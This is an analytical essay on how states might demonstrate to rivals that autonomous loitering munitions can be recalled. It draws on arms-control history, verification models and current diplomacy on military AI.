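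Their model also fits a stop function. Suppose the owner promises that its drones will always obey a stop order, in return for some concession from the rival. The owner may be tempted to remove the function quietly, because a drone that ignores every stop order also ignores forged ones. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the promise holds if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the benefit of the agreement that the owner stands to lose, and G is what the owner gains if it succeeds in cheating. An attempt to cheat costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding within one period. The chance that the rival notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded is τ.

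Suppose S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and λ is 0.2. The temptation on the right is 5, so the rival needs at least a 37.5% chance of noticing. If λ rises to 0.3, perhaps because the owner can remove the function with a software update instead of rewiring each drone, the rival needs about a 71% chance. The model assumes that everyone sees a successful attempt. A missing stop function could stay hidden for years, so the real minimum is probably higher.

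Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, the most monitoring the owner can allow before the rival would do better by attacking. If the maximum were 50% in this example, the agreement would work when λ is 0.2 and fail when it is 0.3. They show that without any security cost, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible.

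Their main evidence comes from negotiations over Iraq's weapons in the 1990s, the conferences between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, inspectors needed access to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it had something to hide, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. A rival could similarly misread a state's refusal to show a stop function, because the refusal looks the same whether the state is protecting a radio or has no stop function.

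The British Admiralty had a different worry in the early 1930s, that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The invented drone has a similar problem, because its test results under jamming support a reliability of only 0.85. Publishing that figure, though honest, might encourage an enemy to bring more jammers.

The great powers managed to limit large warships in that period because spies and newspapers could count ships under construction, and nobody had to admit inspectors. This suggests that a drone's owner should look for a stopping method that the rival can observe by itself.

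The theory is less useful for stop functions in one respect, because their owners also want rivals to learn something. In most of these cases a state feared that its opponent would learn too much. Coe and Vaynman assume that states will publish any information that helps them anyway, which implies that an owner with a good stop function and no secrets at risk would already have shown it. An article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI agreements and warns that past arms control is a better guide to methods than to strategy. A state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning an AI race may see no reason for restraint. Nobody expects a monopoly from a loitering munition, so that warning matters less here.

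### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has previously told a rival about a weapons control while keeping its workings secret. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to fit "permissive links", locks that keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code, to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and other forces, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The memorandum was secret, but that December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He disclosed that they existed and what they were for, but the circuits and codes stayed secret.

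The Soviet Union couldn't check any of this, but it had a reason to believe it because Washington wanted the locks for its own protection. Washington feared that a thief, a rogue officer or an ally's army might use one of the weapons. Soviet engineers later developed locks too, though it's unclear how much the American disclosure influenced them.

Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, noted that thousands of nuclear weapons on American naval vessels still had no such locks almost 30 years later, so a listener could easily have assumed the locks were more widespread than they were. A rival that hears about a stop function should ask which weapons have it.

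The locks were also fairly safe to disclose, because an enemy must physically have the weapon to defeat one. But a stop function responds to a radio signal, so an enemy might attack it from hundreds of kilometres away.

### Destroying a missile after launch

American commanders refused a stop function for nuclear missiles because they feared an enemy could use it. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the land-based missiles, refused to fit operational missiles with the remote destruct equipment used on test flights, because the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in the air. General Thomas Power, who led SAC, thought any recall mechanism would give enemy agents a way to "dud" the weapon.

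Frankel, a physicist, answered with a design in which each missile would hold a secret random number and a satellite would relay a matching number to destroy it. Knowing how the system works wouldn't help an enemy guess the number. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy that got 100 tries before the receiver closed would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing it. The owner could change the numbers regularly and divide each one among several command centres, so that a spy in one place would get only a fragment.

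Frankel conceded that no design can rule out espionage. He therefore added a "disable code", which would switch off the destruct mechanism once leaders had made an irrevocable decision to attack. This deals with SAC's objection quite well. But a rival would know that the owner could switch the mechanism off without outsiders seeing it. Frankel's design also has no way to turn the mechanism back on remotely, so once it was off, leaders who changed their minds could not recall the missiles.

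He also considered what the target country would see. The cheapest method is a signal that disarms the warhead, but the target's radar would still show an incoming missile. An ordinary explosion would be visible, but the owner could stage one that left the warhead intact. The most convincing method he found was a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, because satellites could detect its X-rays. For cruise missiles, he suggested that the missile turn away from its target, climb to where radar can detect it and switch on a beacon.

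In the 1971 Accidents Agreement, the two governments had already promised to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage" after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Frankel found that the United States had deployed nothing that could do this to a missile in flight, and he could find no official study of the idea. Retired submarine commanders told him they were uneasy about it, mainly because it would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. In 2001 former senator Sam Nunn was still proposing that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices (Cole, 2001, *Strategic Weapons*).

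A rival might not welcome the device either. It would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether a warning of attack was false, and they might launch more readily if they thought they could cancel the launch. Frankel mentioned the risk that a president would "play chicken" with missiles in flight, but doubted this was realistic.

### Promises about targets, tubes and launchers

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. American officers aimed some missiles at the open ocean instead. Both governments welcomed the pledge as a sign of better relations, but neither showed the other any targeting data, so each had only the other's word. Crews could also restore the old targets within minutes. The pledge probably reduced the harm from a purely accidental launch, but it gave a rival almost nothing to rely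 on in a crisis.

New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, gave inspectors more to look at. It let each side remove a bomber or missile tube from the nuclear count by converting it so that it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines and converted 41 B-52H bombers, mainly by removing equipment. In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, Russia said it could not confirm that the 56 tubes and 41 bombers were incapable of nuclear use. It objected partly because it thought the Americans could put the equipment back. Counting the converted tubes and bombers would have put the American total at 897, against a limit of 800 launchers and bombers. The United States replied that its methods met the treaty's terms.

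Both sides extended the treaty in 2021 despite the dispute. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. A rival that depends on visits can lose them when relations are at their worst.

The dispute over Aegis Ashore, an American missile-defence system with sites in Romania and Poland, was partly about software. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned land-based cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Russia said the sites broke the treaty because their launchers closely resemble ones on American warships that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors. The State Department answered that the sites lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Russia could see the launchers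 but had no chance to check what was connected to them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a similar difficulty with technology that has civilian and military uses, when states want to limit one use without giving up the other.

The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States fired a land-based version of the Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania and Poland. The Pentagon said the launcher was set up differently from the ones at those two sites. President Putin said a software change would be enough to let those launchers fire Tomahawks too, and doubted that Washington would tell the Europeans. Early in 2022 the United States offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that the two sites held no Tomahawks, if Russia opened two of its own missile bases to inspection. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the idea went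 no further.

### Why a weld persuades and software doesn't

Russia's 2018 complaint left out another American bomber, the B-1. The Air Force had made the B-1 conventional-only by welding metal sleeves into the attachment points for cruise-missile pylons and removing cable connectors that only nuclear weapons use. Russian inspectors could look at the welds, and undoing them would require cutting metal on every aircraft.

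The changes to the submarines and B-52s were physical, like the B-1's, so the difference between the B-1 and the disputed weapons isn't simply hardware versus software. A rival seems to care whether it can see the change with its own eyes or instruments, how long the owner would need to reverse it, and whether the reversal would leave a trace. The weld does well on all three. Removing a part does worse, because somebody may have kept it. Software and targeting data do badly on all three, since an owner can change them overnight without altering anything an inspector can see. Attestation could help with the software, but only if the rival trusts the chip.

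Proving that a drone can be stopped is a different problem from the one at the Aegis sites, where the United States had to prove that a launcher could *not* do something, the same difficulty as with the rumoured F-35 switch. The rival's doubt is about whether the stop function works on drones it hasn't seen, and whether it will still work the following week. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) ask how useful physical controls are for digital technology, and whether states should regulate objects or behaviour. An owner might do a little of both by making part of the stop function physical.

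Suppose each drone has a separate stop receiver with its own battery. The receiver is wired to a switch in the warhead's firing circuit, and the whole assembly is sealed in resin. Removal takes two hours per drone, so 50 technicians working eight hours a day would need ten days to remove it from 2,000 drones. Halfway through, half of the drones would lack the receiver, and a check of ten random drones would fail to find one of these only about once in 1,000 times. But to be sure of catching the removal before it was finished, the rival would have to visit at least every ten days, and few states would allow that.

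Permanence also prevents the owner from quickly fixing a flaw that an enemy finds in the receiver. Engineers could keep the decoding of orders in replaceable software and make only the wire and the switch permanent, but the rival would then have to trust the part that decides which orders the drone obeys.

### Managed access

*Managed access* is inspection under rules that let visitors check one agreed fact while other details stay hidden. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has detailed rules for it. During a surprise inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. If the host can't open every building, the inspectors may choose some at random. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have had little testing in practice.

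The INF Treaty is a better-tested example. Early American proposals for inspections "anytime, anywhere" failed, partly because Washington realised it couldn't accept such inspections on its own soil. The final treaty gave inspectors continuous access to only one production plant on each side. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The Americans knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but judged that the treaty gave them enough transparency.

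For the invented drone, a visit could run as follows.

1. The rival's inspectors pick ten drones by serial number from a depot.
2. The owner removes the warheads and covers the cameras and main computer. The stop receiver, the wire and the switch stay visible.
3. Technicians connect a box to the firing circuit. Its lamp is green while the circuit is live and red when it is dead.
4. An operator sends a stop order to each drone, and everybody watches the lamp.
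5. Testers repeat this while jamming the receiver at a strength that both sides fixed before the visit.

The rival may suspect that the owner rigged the lamp in the box, and the owner won't let the rival bring electronics that might record something else. The owner could build ten identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If one box is rigged, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors choose it for use and miss the rigging. If two or more are rigged, the inspectors will take at least one home.

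The jammer needs the most care. A rival that may choose the strength of each test can quickly find the drone's limit, even if it sees only a green or red lamp. By starting in the middle of the range and moving up or down after each result, it can find the limit among 32 possible strengths in five tests. If one strength is fixed in advance, the rival learns only whether the limit lies above or below it, however many drones it tests.

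The rival would learn that ten drones it chose had cut off their warheads on command, under one known level of jamming. If a fifth of the drones in the depot had no working stop, the rival would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. It would still not know what drones elsewhere would do, or whether the covered computer can fire the warhead by another route. Inspectors would also learn a few things the owner had not meant to show, such as how many drones the depot holds and how well its staff work.

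### Showing the function without its codes

An owner that doesn't want a rival in its depots can let the rival watch from a distance. The owner could fly the drone over the sea towards an empty marker, within range of the rival's coastal radar. A rival officer on an open telephone line says "stop" at a moment he chooses, and the operator sends the order. The rival only needs to see the drone turn away.

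An officer may suspect that the owner programmed the turn in advance. The attack run lasts 40 seconds, and the drone should turn within about 5 seconds of the call. A turn preset for a random moment would fall in those 5 seconds about one time in eight, and would do so in three runs in a row about one time in 512.

Frankel's point about random numbers applies here too. If the owner signs its stop orders as it would for an ally, the rival could record every signal and still be unable to send an order of its own. The recording would reveal the signal's frequency and strength. To hide these, the owner could transmit on a dozen frequencies at once, with the real order on one or two of them. The rival's radar would also measure the drone's speed, its turning circle and how visible it is to radar. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better monitoring doesn't always make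 arms control easier, because states can use the same information to gain a military advantage. Better radars and satellites would make this demonstration more convincing, but they would also give the rival more information to use against the drone.

The owner could invite the rival to try to stop the drone with forged signals. If the rival fails, the owner has only weak evidence that its codes are sound, because a rival that had found a way in would be foolish to reveal it in a demonstration instead of saving it for a war.

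After three timely turns, the rival would know that the owner can stop this drone when told to. It would not know whether an operator would notice a fault without a telephone call, whether the owner has a disable code of the kind Frankel proposed, or whether the drones in service are like this one. In a real incident, the owner could give the rival the drone's position and the time it will turn, as Frankel suggested for missiles. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes ten minutes to cover 30 km, which leaves time for a call during the approach but not once the attack run has begun.

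To make the turn easier to see, the drone could climb after a stop, like Frankel's cruise missile. Crews would dislike this in wartime because a climbing drone is easier to shoot down. They might ask to switch the climb off, and the rival then couldn't tell a stopped drone from one that had flown out of its radar's view.

### A neutral witness

A third party that both sides trust could inspect everything and tell the rival only whether the claim holds. Coe and Vaynman write that this would in principle remove the trade-off. In practice, each side has to believe that the third party will report cheating and that the other side can't get at its secrets through it. They cite the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s as a warning because the United States reportedly infiltrated it.

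For the invented drone, the witness might be a team of engineers from a state outside the dispute. They would read the full test report, including the row on jamming, attend some surprise drills and compare the software on drones in service with the tested release. Every six months they would publish one sentence, agreed on by both governments, saying that the drone met its claim in all the conditions listed. The schedule matters because if the engineers published only when they had good news, the rival couldn't tell a failure from a delay.

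Twice a year, the rival would learn one fact, on better evidence than it could get from a depot or a radar screen. Its doubts would then be about the engineers rather than the drone. It might ask who pays them, whether their government sells weapons to the owner, and whether they would have recognised a bypass in the code. The owner would worry about what the engineers remember when they go home.

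The owner could divide the work, as Frankel proposed dividing the codes. One team would examine the radio, another would read the software and a third would watch the flights. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance each year of penetrating any one team, independently of the others. Using three teams instead of one would cut its chance of learning everything in a year from 10% to 0.1%, but raise its chance of learning something from 10% to about 27%. Dividing the work would also make the witness less useful to the rival, because nobody on the three teams would know whether the radio one team approved was connected to the software another had read.

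## Whether demonstration builds confidence between rivals

Inspections or neutral engineers may convince a rival that the owner can stop its drones. That belief works as a confidence-building measure only if it changes how the rival acts, probably at night and with a few minutes to decide.

A hypothetical crisis can test this. One of the loitering munitions is patrolling near the border when its satellite navigation fails, and it drifts across toward a radar post. The rival's commander sees it 15 km away, five minutes from the post, and can't count on shooting it down. He can shell the launch crew at once or wait to see whether the drone turns back. If the attack is deliberate, waiting will let the crew move and launch more drones, but if it is a mistake, shelling them could start a war that neither government wants.

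Let the cost of waiting for a drone that never turns back be 1, and the cost of an unwanted war 3. The chance that the crossing is a mistake is p, and the chance that the owner stops a stray drone in time is s. Waiting prevents the war with probability p × s and costs 1 in every other case, so it is the better choice when:

3 × p × s > 1 − p × s, which simplifies to p × s > 0.25

### Why proof might make a rival wait

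Before any demonstration, the commander puts the chance that the drone has strayed by mistake at 30%, and he guesses that the owner would stop a stray drone half the time. That gives a 15% chance that the drone is there by mistake and will be stopped, so he shells the crew. After a convincing demonstration, he replaces the 50% with 97%, the invented drone's success rate with a clear signal. The combined chance rises to 29%, so he waits, and the drone turns back.

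The underlying worry, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe it in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that a country may not know whether anybody meant an autonomous system to fire on its forces. Even a system that crosses a border without firing can inflame a dispute. Horowitz and Scharre compare a system that nobody can recall in time for a ceasefire to the troops at the Battle of New Orleans, who fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty because the news travelled too slowly.

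The demonstration changes the commander's decision only if he thinks the chance of a mistake is between 26% and 50%. Below that range he shells the crew even with the proof, and above it he waits even without it.

Showing that a weapon can be recalled probably would have made little difference in two recent incidents. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 km inside Pakistan. The missile had no warhead and the period was quiet, and Pakistan didn't retaliate, although India took two days to admit the accident. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night. Belarus said that jamming had sent them off course, but Polish leaders rejected the idea of a mistake, largely because there were so many. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down, and nobody struck back at Russia. Fear of war with a nuclear power probably explains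 the restraint in both cases better than any belief that the weapons could be recalled. A demonstration would matter most between rivals who are less afraid of fighting each other.

### Ability and willingness

The owner may be able to stop the drone and choose not to. Its leaders might want to destroy the rival's radar and blame a machine. An officer might hesitate because his superiors have punished people for wasting drones. In the example, the commander has to multiply 0.97 by the chance that the owner would want to stop the drone. If he puts that chance below about 86%, the total falls under 0.25 and he shells the crew.

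A demonstration tells a rival almost nothing about whether the owner is willing to stop a real attack, because stopping an attack on a marker in an empty field uses only a little fuel. Evidence of willingness has to come from choices that require the owner to give something up. The owner could publish standing orders that let any operator stop a drone on the wrong side of the border without asking permission. It could show that it has called off real attacks when in doubt, or that it has punished the people responsible for an accident, as India did when it dismissed three officers over the missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. It could also announce that it won't treat the shooting down of a stray drone as a hostile act, which the rival could act on immediately, whatever it thinks of the owner's motives.

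The owner could try programming the drone to abandon any attack across the border, so that stopping it would not depend on the owner's willingness. But the hypothetical drone crossed because its navigation had failed, so it would not detect that it was on the wrong side.

A demonstration should indirectly make a state a little more willing to recall its drones, because the state can no longer claim that it was unable to. If Russia had shown its neighbours that it could recall the drones that entered Poland, its officials would have had to explain why they let them fly on. Losing that excuse also gives a state that likes to probe its neighbours' borders a good reason never to demonstrate that it can recall its drones.

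### Jamming on the night

The rival watched the demonstration in peacetime, probably with a clear signal, but under jamming the hypothetical drone stops only 53% of the time. At that rate, p × s falls to 0.16, and the commander who knows this shells the crew, as he would have without the demonstration.

A commander who doesn't know it may make a worse mistake. Suppose he waits, relying on 0.97, and the drone keeps coming. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the crossing was a mistake is then:

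p × (1 − s) ÷ (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p)

With p at 0.3 and s at 0.97, this is about 1%, so he is almost certain that the attack is deliberate. If jamming has actually cut s to 0.53, the correct figure is about 17%. The demonstration has made him wait, but it also leads him to treat a failed stop as an act of war. Horowitz and Scharre have a similar concern about painting or lighting drones to show how autonomous they are. They warn that signals a rival trusts but misunderstands could be at least as dangerous as ambiguity.

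Units on a tense border routinely jam drones, so the rival's own jamming could keep the stop order from arriving. The two sides could agree that the rival will pause its jamming for, say, 60 seconds while the owner sends the order. But if the attack is deliberate, the pause gives the attacker a minute without jamming, so few commanders would allow it unless they already thought the attack was probably a mistake. It would help more if the owner had said beforehand what the drone does when it loses contact, although the rival could then exploit that information.

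### Riskier deployment

Commanders who trust the stop function may send drones on flights they would otherwise avoid. Suppose an army flies 200 patrols a month near the border, and one in 1,000 strays across and starts an attack. That is one attack every five months. If operators stop 97% of them, one gets through about every 14 years, and the army would have to fly 33 times as many patrols to undo the benefit. If jamming reduces the share stopped to 53%, slightly more than twice as many patrols would undo it. The army could also nearly undo it without extra flights, by moving the patrol line closer to the border so that strays become twice as common.

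The objection is therefore weak if the stop works, but fairly strong if commanders overrate it. Nobody seems to have measured how commanders respond, so the size of the effect is a guess. Leaders may also send drones towards the border as a threat, the risk that Frankel raised for recallable missiles, and the rival may act before it knows whether the drones will be stopped.

CNAS also points out that if one state teaches another how to test its AI properly, the other may end up with better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre leave each state to weigh the danger of a rival's unsafe systems against the danger of its effective ones. A stop function raises this problem less than most measures do, because being able to recall a drone does not make it much more dangerous to a neighbour.

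### What the proposals contain

Researchers have proposed many confidence-building measures for military AI, but the main proposals don't include one state showing another that it can stop a weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar danger but suggest different measures. One is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, with notice of deployments in disputed areas and possibly a hotline. Another is to put some zones off limits to autonomous systems. In the invented crisis, such a zone 20 km wide on the owner's side would have given the crew another 400 seconds to notice the drift. Horowitz and Scharre also see value in the Pentagon publishing its AI principles, including the "governable" one, but add that a state has to act on such norms.

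*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* is a 2024 report by Puscas for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Puscas asked officials from a range of countries to score ten possible measures from 1 to 4, first for how politically acceptable each was and then for how much good it would do. The selection below covers the measures closest to a stop function.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
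| --- | --- | --- |
| Military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Sharing best practice on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publishing how a state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| A code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Deactivation wasn't on the list. The officials did discuss "some form of mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour", which the owner in the invented crisis could use to tell the rival that the drone had gone astray. The scores come from one workshop, and Puscas warns against reading them as the view of all states. They suggest that officials like talking about dangerous scenarios and sharing general lessons, but are less keen on anything that exposes a particular weapon or creates a new body. A stop demonstration exposes a particular weapon, so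 it would probably score closer to the code of conduct than to the talks.

Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, divides confidence-building measures into two kinds. Capability-based measures, such as data exchanges and verification agreements, concern what a state has. Behaviour-based measures, such as hotlines and regular talks, concern how states deal with each other. Romansky, an analyst at a Dutch think tank, argues that exchanges of information can work without verification if they concentrate on behaviour. A stop demonstration doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because the owner displays a capability to persuade the rival about its future behaviour. The invented commander's difficulty with willingness arises because showing that a system can be stopped doesn't show that its owner will stop it.

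Romansky looks for lessons in the European Union's AI Act, which excludes purely military systems. Article 14 requires that people who oversee a high-risk civilian system can, where appropriate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. European governments have accepted this duty for some recruitment software, and it is clearer than any duty the 2023 declaration contains for weapons.

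Irma Argüello, who founded a security think tank in Argentina, comes closest to naming deactivation. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) wants states to agree on criteria for suspending systems, channels for reporting incidents and ways to tell an accident or malfunction from a deliberate act. She also wants operators to learn how to suspend or override AI. But she wants each state to build these abilities at home and doesn't propose showing them to a rival. She aims for predictability because she thinks waiting for trust is unrealistic. "The worst time to build communication channels is during a crisis," Argüello writes, and the five minutes in the example support her point.

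### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, already has rules for showing weapons to rivals. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted the current version in 2011. The document is politically but not legally binding. Four of its rules are relevant to a stop function.

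- A state that deploys a new type of major weapon in the area covered must demonstrate it to all the others within a year.
- A state must give 42 days' notice of exercises above certain sizes, such as 9,000 troops, and invite observers at 13,000.
- After a hazardous military incident, the state whose forces were involved should explain it, and any state affected can ask for clarification.
- Each state names a point of contact for such incidents.

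Miotto (2025), of the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states should voluntarily apply these rules to weapons that use AI. He expects states to refuse inspections of their software, so he proposes that they show the hardware instead. A state could demonstrate how an armoured vehicle finds its way without revealing the algorithm or the training data. In his example, which closely resembles the invented incident, an AI-powered drone's navigation fails and it strays into a rival's airspace. He would use the points of contact to reassure the neighbour quickly.

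Miotto doesn't mention deactivation, and the demonstrations he describes would have a different effect. He expects a state to take part to show off advances in its defences. Visitors who watch a vehicle find its own way learn that it works well, which may worry them more, while those who watch a drone break off an attack learn about a limit on it. He also suggests that a neighbour may care more about why a state has put an AI drone on the border than about whether its software works. He is probably right on an ordinary day, but less so once the drone has crossed the border.

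Adapting the document to stop functions would require several changes. Its list of major weapons covers systems such as tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, and a loitering munition isn't clearly any of these. Its thresholds for exercises count troops and heavy equipment, so 50 people flying 500 drones could stay below all of them. The duty to demonstrate applies only once for each new type, so it would miss software updates. Instead, any release that makes the stop slower or less reliable than the owner has claimed could trigger a new demonstration.

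The state would also have to say what counts as proof. Puscas reproduces questions that a UN expert group drew up in 2013 for confidence-building measures in outer space. Some are about carrying out a measure, and others are about demonstrating that a state has carried it out. The questions about demonstration adapt quite well to showing that military AI can be switched off.

| Question | A possible answer for the invented drone |
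| --- | --- |
| Who can confirm it? | Visiting officers, who choose the drone and the moment of the stop |
| What should the owner demonstrate? | The drone breaking off an attack run, and what it does when jamming cuts the link |
| Why does confirmation matter? | A neighbour may have to decide whether to wait for a stray drone to turn back |
| When does it happen? | Within a year of deployment, and again after a release that weakens the stop |
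| How do visitors confirm it? | They compare their own timing with the claim that the owner wrote down beforehand |

The incident rule needs the smallest change and might be the most useful. A state explaining a stray drone could say when its operators noticed the fault, when they sent the stop order and whether the order worked. If it had deposited a code for the flight log on the night of the incident, the neighbour could later check the explanation.

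States have been able to avoid the rules when it suited them. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just under the threshold for inviting observers, and Western governments thought the true figure was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the document to ask Russia about the forces gathering near the Ukrainian border. Kyiv said Russia ignored the request. Russia invaded within two weeks. Miotto thinks the document is unlikely to be amended soon, because the war has destroyed much of the trust negotiators would need. He therefore proposes voluntary steps based on it, and recommends that states outside Europe copy the parts they like.

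### Selective transparency

Voluntary steps let the owner decide what to reveal. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, another CIGI paper, Marijan (2025) doubts that armed forces will choose to reveal much. They tend to use "transparency" to mean that their own operators understand a system. She thinks outside evaluation is unlikely because the systems are secret, and even allies may withhold information. She cites the political scientist James Marquardt, who argues that powerful states pursue transparency for their own strategic purposes.

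A state that chooses which systems to demonstrate can mislead a rival even if every demonstration is honest. Suppose it has ten types of drone and can recall six of them. It demonstrates three, and all three turn back. If the rival had picked the three types at random, it would have seen three successes only one time in six. Because the state picks them, the rival sees three successes every time and becomes too confident that the other drones can be recalled.

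One reply is that a rival can learn from what the owner leaves out. If the rival knows that the owner has ten types of drone and has shown three, it can ask about the other seven and treat silence as a bad sign. This works only if the rival knows the total and the owner isn't staying silent to protect a secret. Horowitz and Scharre reply instead that outsiders can see how a drone behaves even though they can't see its code. If the owner claims that its drones turn back at a given line, every patrol near that line tests the claim, including patrols by types it never showed. These patrols don't test whether the drones obey a stop order, because drones that behave well don't need to be stopped.

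Voluntary promises can also become harder to abandon over time. Puscas reports that when states abruptly abandoned long-standing voluntary practices, in the nuclear field for example, other governments reacted sternly. But in her example from biological weapons, states that have banned the weapons are supposed to exchange reports on their laboratories, and many send nothing or send reports that don't match public information. Some of these failures come from overworked officials rather than deceit, and a rival usually can't tell the difference.

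Marijan thinks that voluntarily sharing information could calm tensions, and she would combine it with legally binding limits and talks between armed forces. For rivals too, the fairest reading of her objection seems to be that voluntary exchanges are useful but should be combined with other measures. A selective demonstration is decent evidence about the drone the owner chose to show but poor evidence about its other drones. The owner should tell the rival, in its written claim, which types the demonstration covers.

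### Where the diplomacy stands

In the official talks, governments have discussed human control at length and proof of it hardly at all.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits bring together governments, companies and researchers. The first was held in The Hague in 2023, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that more than 60 states endorsed, according to Romansky. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the outcome document, and the United States and China did not. The summits can still spread good practice without the endorsement of the two largest military powers, but they can't do much to build confidence between them.

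The UN General Assembly now adopts resolutions on military AI regularly. In 2024, states in its First Committee voted 165 to 2 for the first one, with Russia and North Korea against. Resolution 80/58 followed on 1 December 2025. Argüello notes that it applies international law to the whole life of a military AI system, from design to decommissioning. Discussion continued at informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where she supported a small package of practical help that would include incident channels and exercises. States could join without disclosing sensitive capabilities.

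The negotiations on autonomous weapons, also in Geneva, are older and narrower. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed 11 guiding principles in 2019, and its mandate ran to the convention's review conference in November 2026. States there decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Puscas found that some states want confidence-building measures only alongside a binding treaty, because they fear that voluntary measures will replace one. Others, including Russia, treat them as useful on their own.

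The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2024. Romansky credits that year's contacts with an agreement to emphasise human control over nuclear command and control. That promise concerns who may order a nuclear attack and doesn't cover recalling a conventional drone that has gone astray. Some Chinese interest in wider measures predated the talks. CNAS cites a 2020 article in which Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese army proposed measures on military AI and used the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example.

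### One state, two or many

A state can act without waiting for any of these talks. Horowitz and Scharre describe declarations that one government can make alone, such as a warning that its autonomous ship will fire back if attacked. They compare this to announcing which side of the road one will drive on. The owner of the invented drone might declare, "If one of our drones crosses the border, we'll call you within a minute and turn it back within three. After that, you may shoot it down and we won't retaliate." Both governments gain if the owner keeps this promise, and the rival can check this with its own radar.

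Two rivals can go further by agreeing on a pause in jamming, a telephone line and the evidence each will accept. The record of such agreements is mixed. Washington and Moscow used their hotline, set up in 1963, during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. China and India fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements, but Horowitz and Scharre think those agreements probably kept the death toll down, since both sides mostly avoided firearms.

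| Version | What it could offer on stop functions | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | A public promise about stray drones, a demonstration open to the rival, permission to shoot strays down | The owner chooses what to show and can withdraw the promise |
| Bilateral | An incident line, a pause in jamming, demonstrations in turn, each side's codes held by the other | Needs some cooperation, and rivals may end it in the crisis it was meant for |
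| Multilateral | Common definitions of disengagement and deactivation, a format for incident reports, demonstrations for all members | Slow, often subject to a veto, and likely to settle on the least that everyone accepts |

Officials at the UNIDIR workshop mostly saw regional and global measures as complementary. Several noted that rivals had traditionally agreed on such measures either directly or at the United Nations, and that talks start more easily once everyone knows which uses they cover. A stray armed drone is a specific enough case. The two governments on either side of the invented border could agree on the telephone number and the three-minute promise in a few meetings, test them with an unarmed drone, and leave the definitions to the talks in Geneva.
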